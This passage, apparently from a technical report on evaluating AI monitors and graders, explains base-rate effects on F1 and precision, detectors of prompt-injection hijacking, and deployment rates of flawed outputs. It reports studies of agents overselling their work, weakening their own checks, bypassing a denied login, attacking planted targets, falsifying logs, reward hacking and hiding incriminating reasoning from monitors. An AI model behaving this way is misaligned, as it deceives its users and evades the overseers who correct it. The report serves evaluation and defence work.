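When flaws are rare, even a useless evaluator can also look good if it is judged by the outputs it passes. Suppose an evaluator flags half of all outputs by tossing a coin. Given 10,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, it passes about 5,000, of which about 4,950 are sound. A team could truthfully report that 99% of the outputs its evaluator passed were sound. An evaluator that accepts everything would also reach 99%, and if only 0.1% of outputs were flawed, both would reach 99.9%.

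At a base rate of 1%, the monitor in the table passes 8,920 outputs, and 99.9% of them are sound, compared with 99% of those the coin passes. That difference looks trivial, yet the monitor lets through 10 flaws and the coin lets through 50. The difference is clearer in their miss rates, which are 10% and 50%.

### The score for flagging everything

An evaluator that flags every output has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. The formula for F1 then reduces to:

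F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A grader that flags every item has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced benchmark and 0.04 at a base rate of 2%. An F1 below 0.67 on a balanced benchmark is therefore worse than flagging everything, and an F1 of 0.70 is barely better.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' runs and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main measure is F1, and 301 of its 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models tested, all released in 2024 or 2025. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57.

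Wang and colleagues describe all five models as able to tell safe records from unsafe ones, but Claude 3 Haiku barely could. Its published error rates imply an F1 of about 0.57 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.51, where 0.50 is chance. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.702, and the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, imply nearly the same F1, about 0.70. Yet o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records, the lowest rate of all, while Llama wrongly flagged 96%. If 2% of runs were unsafe, about a quarter of o3-mini's flags would be correct, compared with one in fifty of Llama's.

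The two models tie on F1 because it doesn't count the safe records a model correctly accepts. Llama's many false alarms lower its F1, but it catches nearly every unsafe record, while o3-mini catches about 55%. Balanced accuracy does count correct acceptances, and it is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama.

The same thing happened on *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a balanced benchmark of plans that stop before their first openly unethical step. The monitor must predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored an F1 of 0.667 by flagging practically every plan in four of the five subject areas. Eleven of the 19 monitors scored lower, including GPT-4o at 0.613 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 0.455. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 38% of the unethical plans, but at a base rate of 8%, about 90% of its flags would be correct. Only about 8% of Gemma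 3 4B's flags would be correct, no better than picking plans at random.

### Rankings that reverse

A balanced benchmark can therefore rank monitors in the wrong order. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on spotting false citations, such as invented papers or real papers with the wrong authors. In its main public test set, 54% of the citations were false, but it treats about 2% as realistic for conference submissions. The next table adds the F1 each checker would have at 2%, calculated from its published error rates.

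| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | F1 at 54% | F1 at 2% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.89 | 0.19 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.73 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.63 | 0.24 | 16% |

On the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores lower than a grader that flags every citation. But at a base rate of 2% non-genuine citations, Gemini's F1 is nearly five times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek flags 70% of genuine citations, which lowers its benchmark F1 only a little because the test set contains few of them.

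Gemini also overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 when 2% of citations are false, but this is a weaker reason to choose it. Among 1,000 citations, 20 of them false, Sonnet would find about 18 of the false ones and wrongly flag 158 others. Gemini would find about 10 and wrongly flag 49. F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a conference may not. A false alarm takes a person a few minutes to check, and it amounts to a false accusation if nobody checks it. So recomputing F1 at a realistic base rate corrects the worst errors in the ranking, but it isn't enough to choose between two checkers with different strengths.

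### Detectors of hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. Detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that mixed attacks or other anomalies with ordinary runs, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set. A detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.28 at the lower end and 0.93 at the upper end, so F1 scores from different evaluations are not comparable. None of the eleven varied the share of attacks to test detectors when attacks are rare.

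Abbasi and colleagues then ran that test on several detectors, using AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent runs. One of their measures was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so it does not depend on the base rate.

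| Detector | AUROC | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Small neural network that reads the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |

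The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, has a respectable AUROC, and its error rates imply an F1 of about 0.79 on the test set, where half of the runs were attacks. If only 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.076. Out of 1,000 runs, it would raise about 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1%, one alert in 250 would be real.

The neural network's AUROC is only slightly higher, yet its precision is three times as high, because it raises fewer than a quarter as many false alarms. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt for checking, with a language model, whether each action serves the user's request. More than nine in ten of its alerts would be false with either language model.

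The word-frequency classifier did well on AgentDrift because the benchmark's scripts wrote attacks and ordinary runs from different templates, which let it tell the two apart by their wording. On recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.52 and flagged nothing at its original threshold. Even on AgentDrift, its precision of 100% is based on zero false alarms among 825 ordinary runs. The true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would put precision at 77%.

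Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson described it for intrusion detection, where software watches computer systems for break-ins. Ordinary events outnumber attacks so heavily that even a small false alarm rate can make most alerts false.

### Measures to report instead of F1

A monitor's catch rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate determine how it performs in a given stream. No single number can represent all three, so every proposed replacement for F1 leaves something out.

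#### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy and J don't account for the base rate. In the earlier example from Collot and colleagues, which had 83 violations in 1,000 responses, J is higher for the grader that catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. If only 1% of responses were violations and the error rates stayed the same, that grader would raise about 36 more false alarms for each extra catch. J would not change, so a team cannot use J to judge whether the extra catches are worth the extra reading.

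J is an incomplete guide even for comparing models. A grader with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between two models, but its false alarms also add random noise to the measured rates. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of the responses are flawed. One grader catches 25% of the flawed responses with a false alarm rate of 2.5%, and another catches 20% with no false alarms. The first grader has the higher J, 0.225 compared with 0.20, despite its false alarms.

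These graders would measure flaw rates of 7% and 4%. The noise in a measured rate y is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), so dividing J by this quantity gives a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is 0.88 for the grader with false alarms and 1.02 for the one without. The grader without false alarms would need about a quarter fewer outputs to detect the same small difference between two models. At a base rate of 1%, it would need only about a tenth as many as the other grader. The grader with the higher J is therefore the worse choice here, at least if the other grader's false alarm rate stays at zero in a larger sample.

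In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, choosing by balanced accuracy found the grader that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But the simulation drew each grader's catch rate and false alarm rate independently from between 0 and 100%, so half of the graders were worse than chance. Such a grader can have a high F1 but not a high J, so balanced accuracy's advantage is probably smaller when all the candidates are reasonable. Collot and colleagues themselves warn that a grader with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and advise also looking at all four outcomes.

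#### The geometric mean

The geometric mean, or g-mean, is the square root of the product of the catch rate and the share of sound outputs accepted. The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains the case for using it to compare how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour in different models from their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of misbehaviour in every model, with a false alarm rate of 1%. For a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, F1 is 0.99. For one that misbehaves 1% of the time, it is 0.66 (the post gives 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66). F1 makes the better-behaved model look harder to monitor, although the monitor works equally well on both. The g-mean is 0.99 for both models, and it is zero for a monitor that flags everything or flags nothing.

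The post also gives the main objection. A monitor with a catch rate of 64% and no false alarms has a g-mean of 0.8, and so does one with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The post's concern is the 36% of misbehaviour that the first monitor misses. But at a base rate of 1%, only about 4% of the second monitor's flags would be correct. Which monitor is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how many flags people can read, and the g-mean includes neither.

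#### The catch rate at a low false alarm rate

Another option is to fix the false alarm rate at a low level, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the catch rate there. This measures performance at thresholds that a team could realistically use. AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that would flag half of the ordinary runs.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false alarm rates. Suppose one detector scores half of the attacks above every ordinary run but cannot distinguish the other half from ordinary runs. Its AUROC is 0.75. A second detector can have the same AUROC if it separates all attacks slightly from ordinary runs, with the two sets of scores forming overlapping normal curves. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first detector catches about 50% of attacks and the second about 9%.

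This measure needs a suspicion score, but many graders return only a yes or no. It also needs a large number of sound cases. Abbasi and colleagues used 825 ordinary runs, where one false alarm is a rate of 0.12%, so that sample is too small to measure the catch rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate with any confidence.

A threshold that gives a low false alarm rate on the benchmark may give a much higher one elsewhere. In one experiment, hiding all the tool names to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools raised the false alarm rate of a logistic regression from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

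#### Precision at a chosen base rate

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate a model's precision at a realistic base rate from its error rates on the benchmark. On *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma 3 27B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, 0.839 against 0.815. But at a base rate of 8%, its precision would be 35%, compared with 100% for GPT-5.4, which raised no false alarms in the test.

The result depends on the base rate, which is usually unknown. The 8% base rate is the share of malicious requests in public collections of chats, which the paper describes as only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If a monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, lowering the base rate from 8% to 1% reduces its precision from 44% to 8%.

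A wrong guess at the base rate doesn't change how monitors rank by precision. As Kim and colleagues point out, that ranking depends only on each monitor's ratio of catch rate to false alarm rate. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, changing the base rate multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the same factor for every monitor. However, a guessed base rate isn't good enough for planning how many people must read the flags.

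Precision also doesn't measure misses. A monitor that flags only the most blatant case in a thousand can have a precision of 100%. *PreAct-Bench* therefore requires both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. None of the seven monitors in its main comparison met both requirements. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical plans.

The most useful report gives the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, with the number of cases behind each, and precision at several base rates. Readers can calculate all the other measures of yes/no verdicts from these, and a team that later learns its own base rate can calculate precision at that rate. A single score is convenient for a leaderboard, and for comparing graders J is at least safer than F1, because an evaluator that flags everything cannot score well on J.

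### When the error rates change too

Recomputing precision at a new base rate assumes that the catch rate and the false alarm rate stay the same. They do if only the proportion of flawed cases changes, but moving from a benchmark to real use nearly always changes what the cases are like as well.

In the hijacking tests, the sound runs were of two kinds. About 73% were ordinary harmless runs, and 27% were "hard negatives", harmless runs meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression wrongly flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the hard ones. Its precision at an attack rate of 2% therefore depends on the mix:

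| Sound runs in the stream | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard, as in the test | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard runs only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold across the three rows, even though the detector, its threshold and the attack rate are the same. In this experiment, replacing ordinary sound runs with hard ones lowered precision as much as cutting the attack rate to about a third of its value.

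The recomputed precision can be too low or too high. Benchmark builders often choose sound cases that resemble the flawed ones, as in the paired cases of *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Everyday traffic may contain fewer such cases, which would make precision in use higher than the recomputed figure. But it also contains things the benchmark lacks, which can make precision lower. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine citations in the main test set of Kim and colleagues, and 76% in a set of more recent papers, many of them published after its training data ended. Changing only the prompt's wording moved false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

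How good a monitor looks can also depend on which benchmark supplies the sound cases. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same catch rate on AgentDrift and AgentDojo, 87% and 88%, but it flagged 31% of the sound runs in AgentDrift and only 3.8% of those in AgentDojo. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 5% using the AgentDrift rates and 32% using the AgentDojo rates. The 95% interval for the AgentDojo precision is 20% to 59%.

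The catch rate can also change between datasets. Huang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict their program's precision on the set with few real announcements, and got 17.7%, close to the measured 18.3%. But they used the catch rate from that same set, about 66%. With the 90% catch rate from the set where every window was real, they would have predicted about 23%. That is still much closer to the measured value than the 95.5% from carrying precision over directly, so using Bayes' rule with an approximate catch rate is much safer than not using it.

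Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false alarm rate separately for each kind of sound case, so that a team can weight the rates by its own mix of cases. If 5% of a team's sound runs were of the hard kind, the logistic regression would have a false alarm rate of about 13% and a precision of about 0.11 at an attack rate of 2%. The team needs a sample of its own traffic to estimate the mix and the base rate, because neither can be learned from a benchmark.

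## How common are flawed outputs in deployment?

Published rates of flawed outputs in real use vary widely. About one GPT-5 Thinking response in 20 contained a major factual error, while about one GPT-5.4 reply in 27,000 contained disallowed self-harm content. A team can use such a figure as a first guess at its own base rate if it knows the denominator and who or what decided which outputs were flawed. Models did most of the labelling, so most of these rates are the share of outputs a grader flagged, and they reflect the grader's errors.

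The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table combines some of these results with an OpenAI chart of factual errors, OpenAI's replays of its coding agents' work, and the research organisation Transluce's study of coding sessions.

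| Flaw | Model | Rate | Share of | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major factual error | GPT-5 Thinking | 4.8% | responses, browsing enabled | not stated on the chart |
| Severe overselling of success | various coding agents | 1.8% | coding sessions | Claude Opus 5 |
| Fabricated facts | GPT-5.4 | 0.32% | replies | GPT-5 Thinking |
| False account of work completed | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | replies | GPT-5 Thinking |
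| Lying about tools | GPT-5.4 | 0.21% | replies | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Disallowed sexual content | GPT-5.4 | 0.11% | replies | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Harassment | GPT-5.4 | 0.063% | replies | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Severe misbehaviour by a coding agent | GPT-5.5 | 0.01% | replayed internal runs | a monitor model |
| Disallowed self-harm content | GPT-5.4 | 0.004% | replies | GPT-5 Thinking |

### Ordinary errors

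In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses had at least one major factual error, compared with 11.6% for the faster GPT-5 model, 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3. On individual claims, GPT-4o did slightly worse than o3, with 12.9% wrong compared with 12.7%.

The definition of an error matters even more than the unit. Williams and colleagues' rate for fabricated facts is a fifteenth of GPT-5 Thinking's rate for major factual errors. They class fabrication as misalignment and let the grader read the model's reasoning, so their category is probably much narrower than factual error. Their rate may still include false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing identifying details from conversations may cause some, perhaps because the grader can no longer see what a reply refers to.

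Narrow tasks can have higher rates of flawed outputs than general chat. The earlier example of 1,000 outputs used a rate of 7.5%, the share of feedback on faulty student programs that human experts found invalid. That rate applies only to this kind of feedback.

### Deceptive answers and shortcuts

Each kind of deception is rare in ChatGPT replies, but the base rate is higher for a monitor that checks for many kinds at once. If no reply fell into more than one of Williams and colleagues' 20 categories, the categories would cover about 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies in total. Most of these replies would show misalignment, such as fabricated facts, and about 0.3% of all replies would contain disallowed content.

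Coding agents do longer tasks, which give them more chances to misreport something. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. A session counted as overselling if the agent's messages would give a reasonable user an overly favourable picture of the work, and as severe if the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to an agent's questions. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

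The 1.8% rate for severe overselling is probably conservative, because the grader had instructions to call a case severe only on strong evidence and to resolve unknowns in the agent's favour. The study also found severe weakening of checks on the agent's own work in 1.9% of sessions, and almost half of those cases came from one user.

A failure rate per conversation cannot be compared directly with a failure rate per reply. Suppose every conversation has ten replies and 0.32% of all replies contain a fabricated fact. If no conversation has more than one such reply, 3.2% of conversations contain a fabrication. If the fabrications all fall in conversations where every reply contains one, the figure is 0.32%. Converting one rate into the other requires data on how failures cluster.

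### Harmful requests and harmful answers

Harmful answers are much rarer than conversations about the topics that can lead to them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combined the two by weighting benchmark failures by how often each topic occurs in real chats:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on the topic

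They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They took the refusal rates from a safety benchmark and the topic shares from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Topic | Benchmark requests not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
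| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column applies the formula to the paper's inputs. The paper gives about 1,150 for violence and extremism and 120 for sexual content, which don't match those inputs. With the corrected figures, the weighting reverses the order of the two largest risks. Haiku fails more often on violence in the benchmark, but sexual content would cause about six times as many failures as violence in deployment.

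The formula assumes that the model fails on real queries about a topic as often as it does on the benchmark's requests. Many real queries about violence or sex are harmless, so the estimates are probably too high.

Williams and colleagues avoided this assumption by cutting real conversations off after a user's message, having the model under study write the next reply, and grading that reply. Their estimates for three GPT-5 models differed from the rates later measured in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.4 when they used public WildChat conversations, and 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. A team that needs only a rough estimate can therefore use public chats in place of private ones.

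### Serious misbehaviour by coding agents

OpenAI used a similar replay to study the coding agents its staff use. It took the beginnings of real runs and had GPT-5.5 continue them, while another model simulated the responses of outside tools. A monitor then rated the severity of each resulting run from 0 to 4. It gave 0.01% of the runs a 3 and none a 4.

That monitor is good at recognising known kinds of misbehaviour. It gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of repeated attempts on 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, and in 69% of attempts on 63 borderline transcripts. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Since people mainly review ratings of 3 and 4, the 0.01% could leave out much of any new kind of severe misbehaviour.

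OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another replay, of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the prevalence of this kind of behaviour as very low. The monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see. Astra also did better in tests that score its actions, which suggests at least some of the improvement is real.

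### Tests built to provoke failure

Safety tests often use prompts chosen because they make models fail, so failure rates in these tests can be hundreds of times higher than in deployment. GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21% of OpenAI's hard harassment prompts, but in 0.063% of ChatGPT replies. If a monitor caught 90% of harassment and wrongly flagged 10% of other replies, about 71% of its flags would be correct on the hard prompts, compared with about 0.6% in ChatGPT.

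The ratio between the failure rate on hard prompts and the failure rate in deployment varies by type of content, so no single factor converts one into the other. For GPT-5.4, the rate on hard prompts was about 60 times the rate in deployment for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and 1,200 times for violence. The model never failed on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it gave disallowed help of this kind in about 11 of every 100,000 replies in deployment.

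Results on hard prompts can even be wrong about whether a failure is becoming more or less common. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of some type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Results on the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13 cases, and replayed conversations did in 12. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

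Tests of agents can also give high failure rates. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models met a barrier such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software. Attacking that target would be cheating. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

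These figures are failure rates given a particular kind of temptation. A deployment rate also depends on how often the temptation arises:

deployment rate = share of runs with the temptation × failure rate when it arises

If one real run in 1,000 met a barrier like the denied login, and the models behaved as they did in the test, Sol would look for a way around it in about 64 of every 100,000 runs and Astra in about 19. The test can't show how often real runs meet such a barrier, because its designers put the barrier there.

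The failure rate given temptation also depends on details of the setup. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs when it was simply given a goal, and in 21% when it was told that nothing else mattered. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant runs, but in only 7.4% when it had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Sol has that policy by default when people use it, so the lower figure is more relevant to users.

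Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own runs and say whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of runs from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This measures whether the model can tell when asked, and it may not consider the question unprompted. But in alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

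#### What natural rates leave out

Failure rates from real use cannot replace rates from tests designed to provoke failures, because ordinary traffic contains few of the situations in which rare failures occur. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably not include. Old conversations also don't show what users will do with a new tool or ability. Tests can create such situations and show that a model is capable of a failure before a user encounters it.

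Provoked tests miss other things, because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. Teams therefore need natural rates to estimate how many flags reviewers will receive and how many of those will be correct. They also need provoked rates to learn what a model does in important but rare conditions.

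Test results agree better with measurements from deployment when the test resembles ordinary traffic. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures on sycophancy for the faster GPT-5 model, which did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages similar to real ones. In early live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, which is about the same improvement. These figures are all relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was.

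Lists of incidents don't give a rate either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The cases show that such behaviour happens, but nobody knows how many runs they came from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, but those were test tasks.

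### Why one deployment's rate does not fit another

When the model changes, some failures can become more common while others become rarer. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while disallowed help with violent wrongdoing fell from 25 to 16.

The rate also changes while the model stays the same. For a typical category in Williams and colleagues' data, it varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment. The researchers conclude that recent traffic is probably a better basis for forecasts than a long history.

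Users and tasks differ too. The ChatGPT sample leaves out business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people might prefer for sensitive requests. A company whose staff mostly upload contracts would learn little about its own base rate from this sample. In the coding study, one user supplied almost half of the severe cases of one behaviour, so adding or losing a single user can change the rate substantially.

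Finally, the rate depends on where in the system a team measures it. OpenAI estimated before release that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would violate its harassment policy. The estimate covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected its other safeguards to lower the rate in actual use.

### Filtering with a lenient grader

A team that discards the outputs a lenient grader rejects lowers the share of flawed outputs only slightly. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the grader rejects about 19 of the 75 flawed outputs and 37 of the 925 sound ones. About 56 of the remaining 944 outputs are flawed, so the flawed share falls from 7.5% to about 6%. The team also discards about two sound outputs for every flawed one.

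In general, the share after filtering is:

flawed share after filtering = base rate × miss rate / [base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)]

A grader with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% would reduce the share from 7.5% to 0.9%.

Filtering can work less well if the team replaces each rejected output instead of dropping it. Suppose the model retries each task until the grader accepts the result. If every task carries the same risk of a flaw, the final share of flawed outputs is again 6.0%. But if the flaws all come from tasks that the model always gets wrong, the grader eventually accepts a flawed output for each of those tasks, and the share stays at 7.5%. Real tasks probably fall between these two cases.

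Running the same grader a second time would lower the share of flawed outputs from 6.0% to 4.7% if its errors were independent, but graders tend to repeat their mistakes. The flawed outputs that pass a filter are the ones its grader is worst at detecting. A monitor placed after the filter therefore has a lower base rate of flawed outputs to work with, and possibly harder cases.

### Training against the same grader

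Training can have the same limited effect as filtering. If it only makes accepted outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, the model ends up producing what the filter would have let through. The flawed share approaches 6.0%, while the share the grader rejects falls from 5.6% toward zero. Someone who saw only the grader's verdicts would think the flaws had almost disappeared.

The true rate can also rise, if training changes how the model works. Suppose the model can do a task carefully or take a shortcut that produces polished but often unfinished work:

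| | Careful work | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 4% | 40% |
| Rejected by the grader | 6% | 2% |

If the model takes the shortcut on just under 10% of tasks, 7.5% of its outputs are flawed and the grader rejects 5.6% of all outputs, as in the original example. The grader accepts the shortcut four percentage points more often than careful work, so training favours it. Once the model takes the shortcut on half of its tasks, the share of flawed outputs has nearly tripled to 22%, while the share the grader rejects has fallen to 4%. This would take a lot of training because the shortcut's advantage is small. If the grader rejected the shortcut more often than careful work, training would favour careful work instead.

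Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in commercial use where one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to get a better score, without changing the model itself. In one case, agents found stored answers to the test and passed every item, although their true failure rate was 32%.

In another case, the model being improved was a grader that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader stopped giving usable ratings, and the software recorded a 3 in place of each one. Since 3 was close to the average reference rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

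In both cases the score improved but the ability it was supposed to measure did not, and in the second case that ability was lost. But the optimiser exploited flaws in the test environment and the surrounding software, so the cases are only indirect evidence about lenient graders. The test sets were also small, with 9 to 100 items each. Testing the shortcut example would require training a model against a lenient grader and having people label its outputs before and after training.

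One suggestive case comes from real traffic, where GPT-5.1 began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. The behaviour occurred in 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues do not trace the increase to a particular grader. Using a replay, they had predicted a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which was too low mostly because the replay did not fully match the real system.

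## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common flaws are. A miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad, but a team that flags an output only when it is more likely flawed than sound treats them as if they were.

### The cost rule

Suppose an output has probability p of being flawed. A flag is a mistake only if the output is sound, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Accepting has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

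p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a review costs $5 whatever it finds, and a flaw that gets through does $500 of damage. A miss then costs $495 more than a catch, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 495), or 1%. It is then worth reviewing even an output that is almost 99% likely to be sound.

A team can instead build the costs into training by changing the mix of sound and flawed examples. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the change needed, but argued that changing the mix has little effect on the classifiers that several standard methods produce. Moving the threshold is simpler, and a team can do it again whenever its costs change.

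### Adjusting a score to the base rate

The cost rule needs the probability of a flaw in deployment. A score from a monitor calibrated on a balanced benchmark is the probability of a flaw in a stream where half of the outputs are flawed. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

deployment odds of a flaw = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in deployment / base-rate odds in the benchmark)

A balanced benchmark has base-rate odds of 1, so adjusting a score for deployment only requires multiplying its odds by the deployment base-rate odds. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At a deployment base rate of 1%, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the adjusted odds are 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16.

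| Score on a balanced benchmark | Probability at a 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If a review costs $5 and a missed flaw costs $500, the team should flag anything with a probability of being flawed above 0.01. At a base rate of 1%, that probability corresponds to a benchmark score of 0.5, so the usual threshold happens to be right. At a base rate of 0.1%, it corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

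Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and base rates affect the best decision only through one ratio:

(base rate × cost of a miss) / ((1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm)

The top of this ratio is the average cost of accepting everything, and the bottom is the average cost of flagging everything. A team unsure of both its base rate and its costs can therefore start by asking which policy would have the lower average cost, and by how much.

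### Four thresholds for one monitor

In this example, a service handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor has a d′ of 3.24, and its scores for bad and sound sessions follow normal curves of equal width. A miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table compares four common ways of choosing the threshold, with total harm expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

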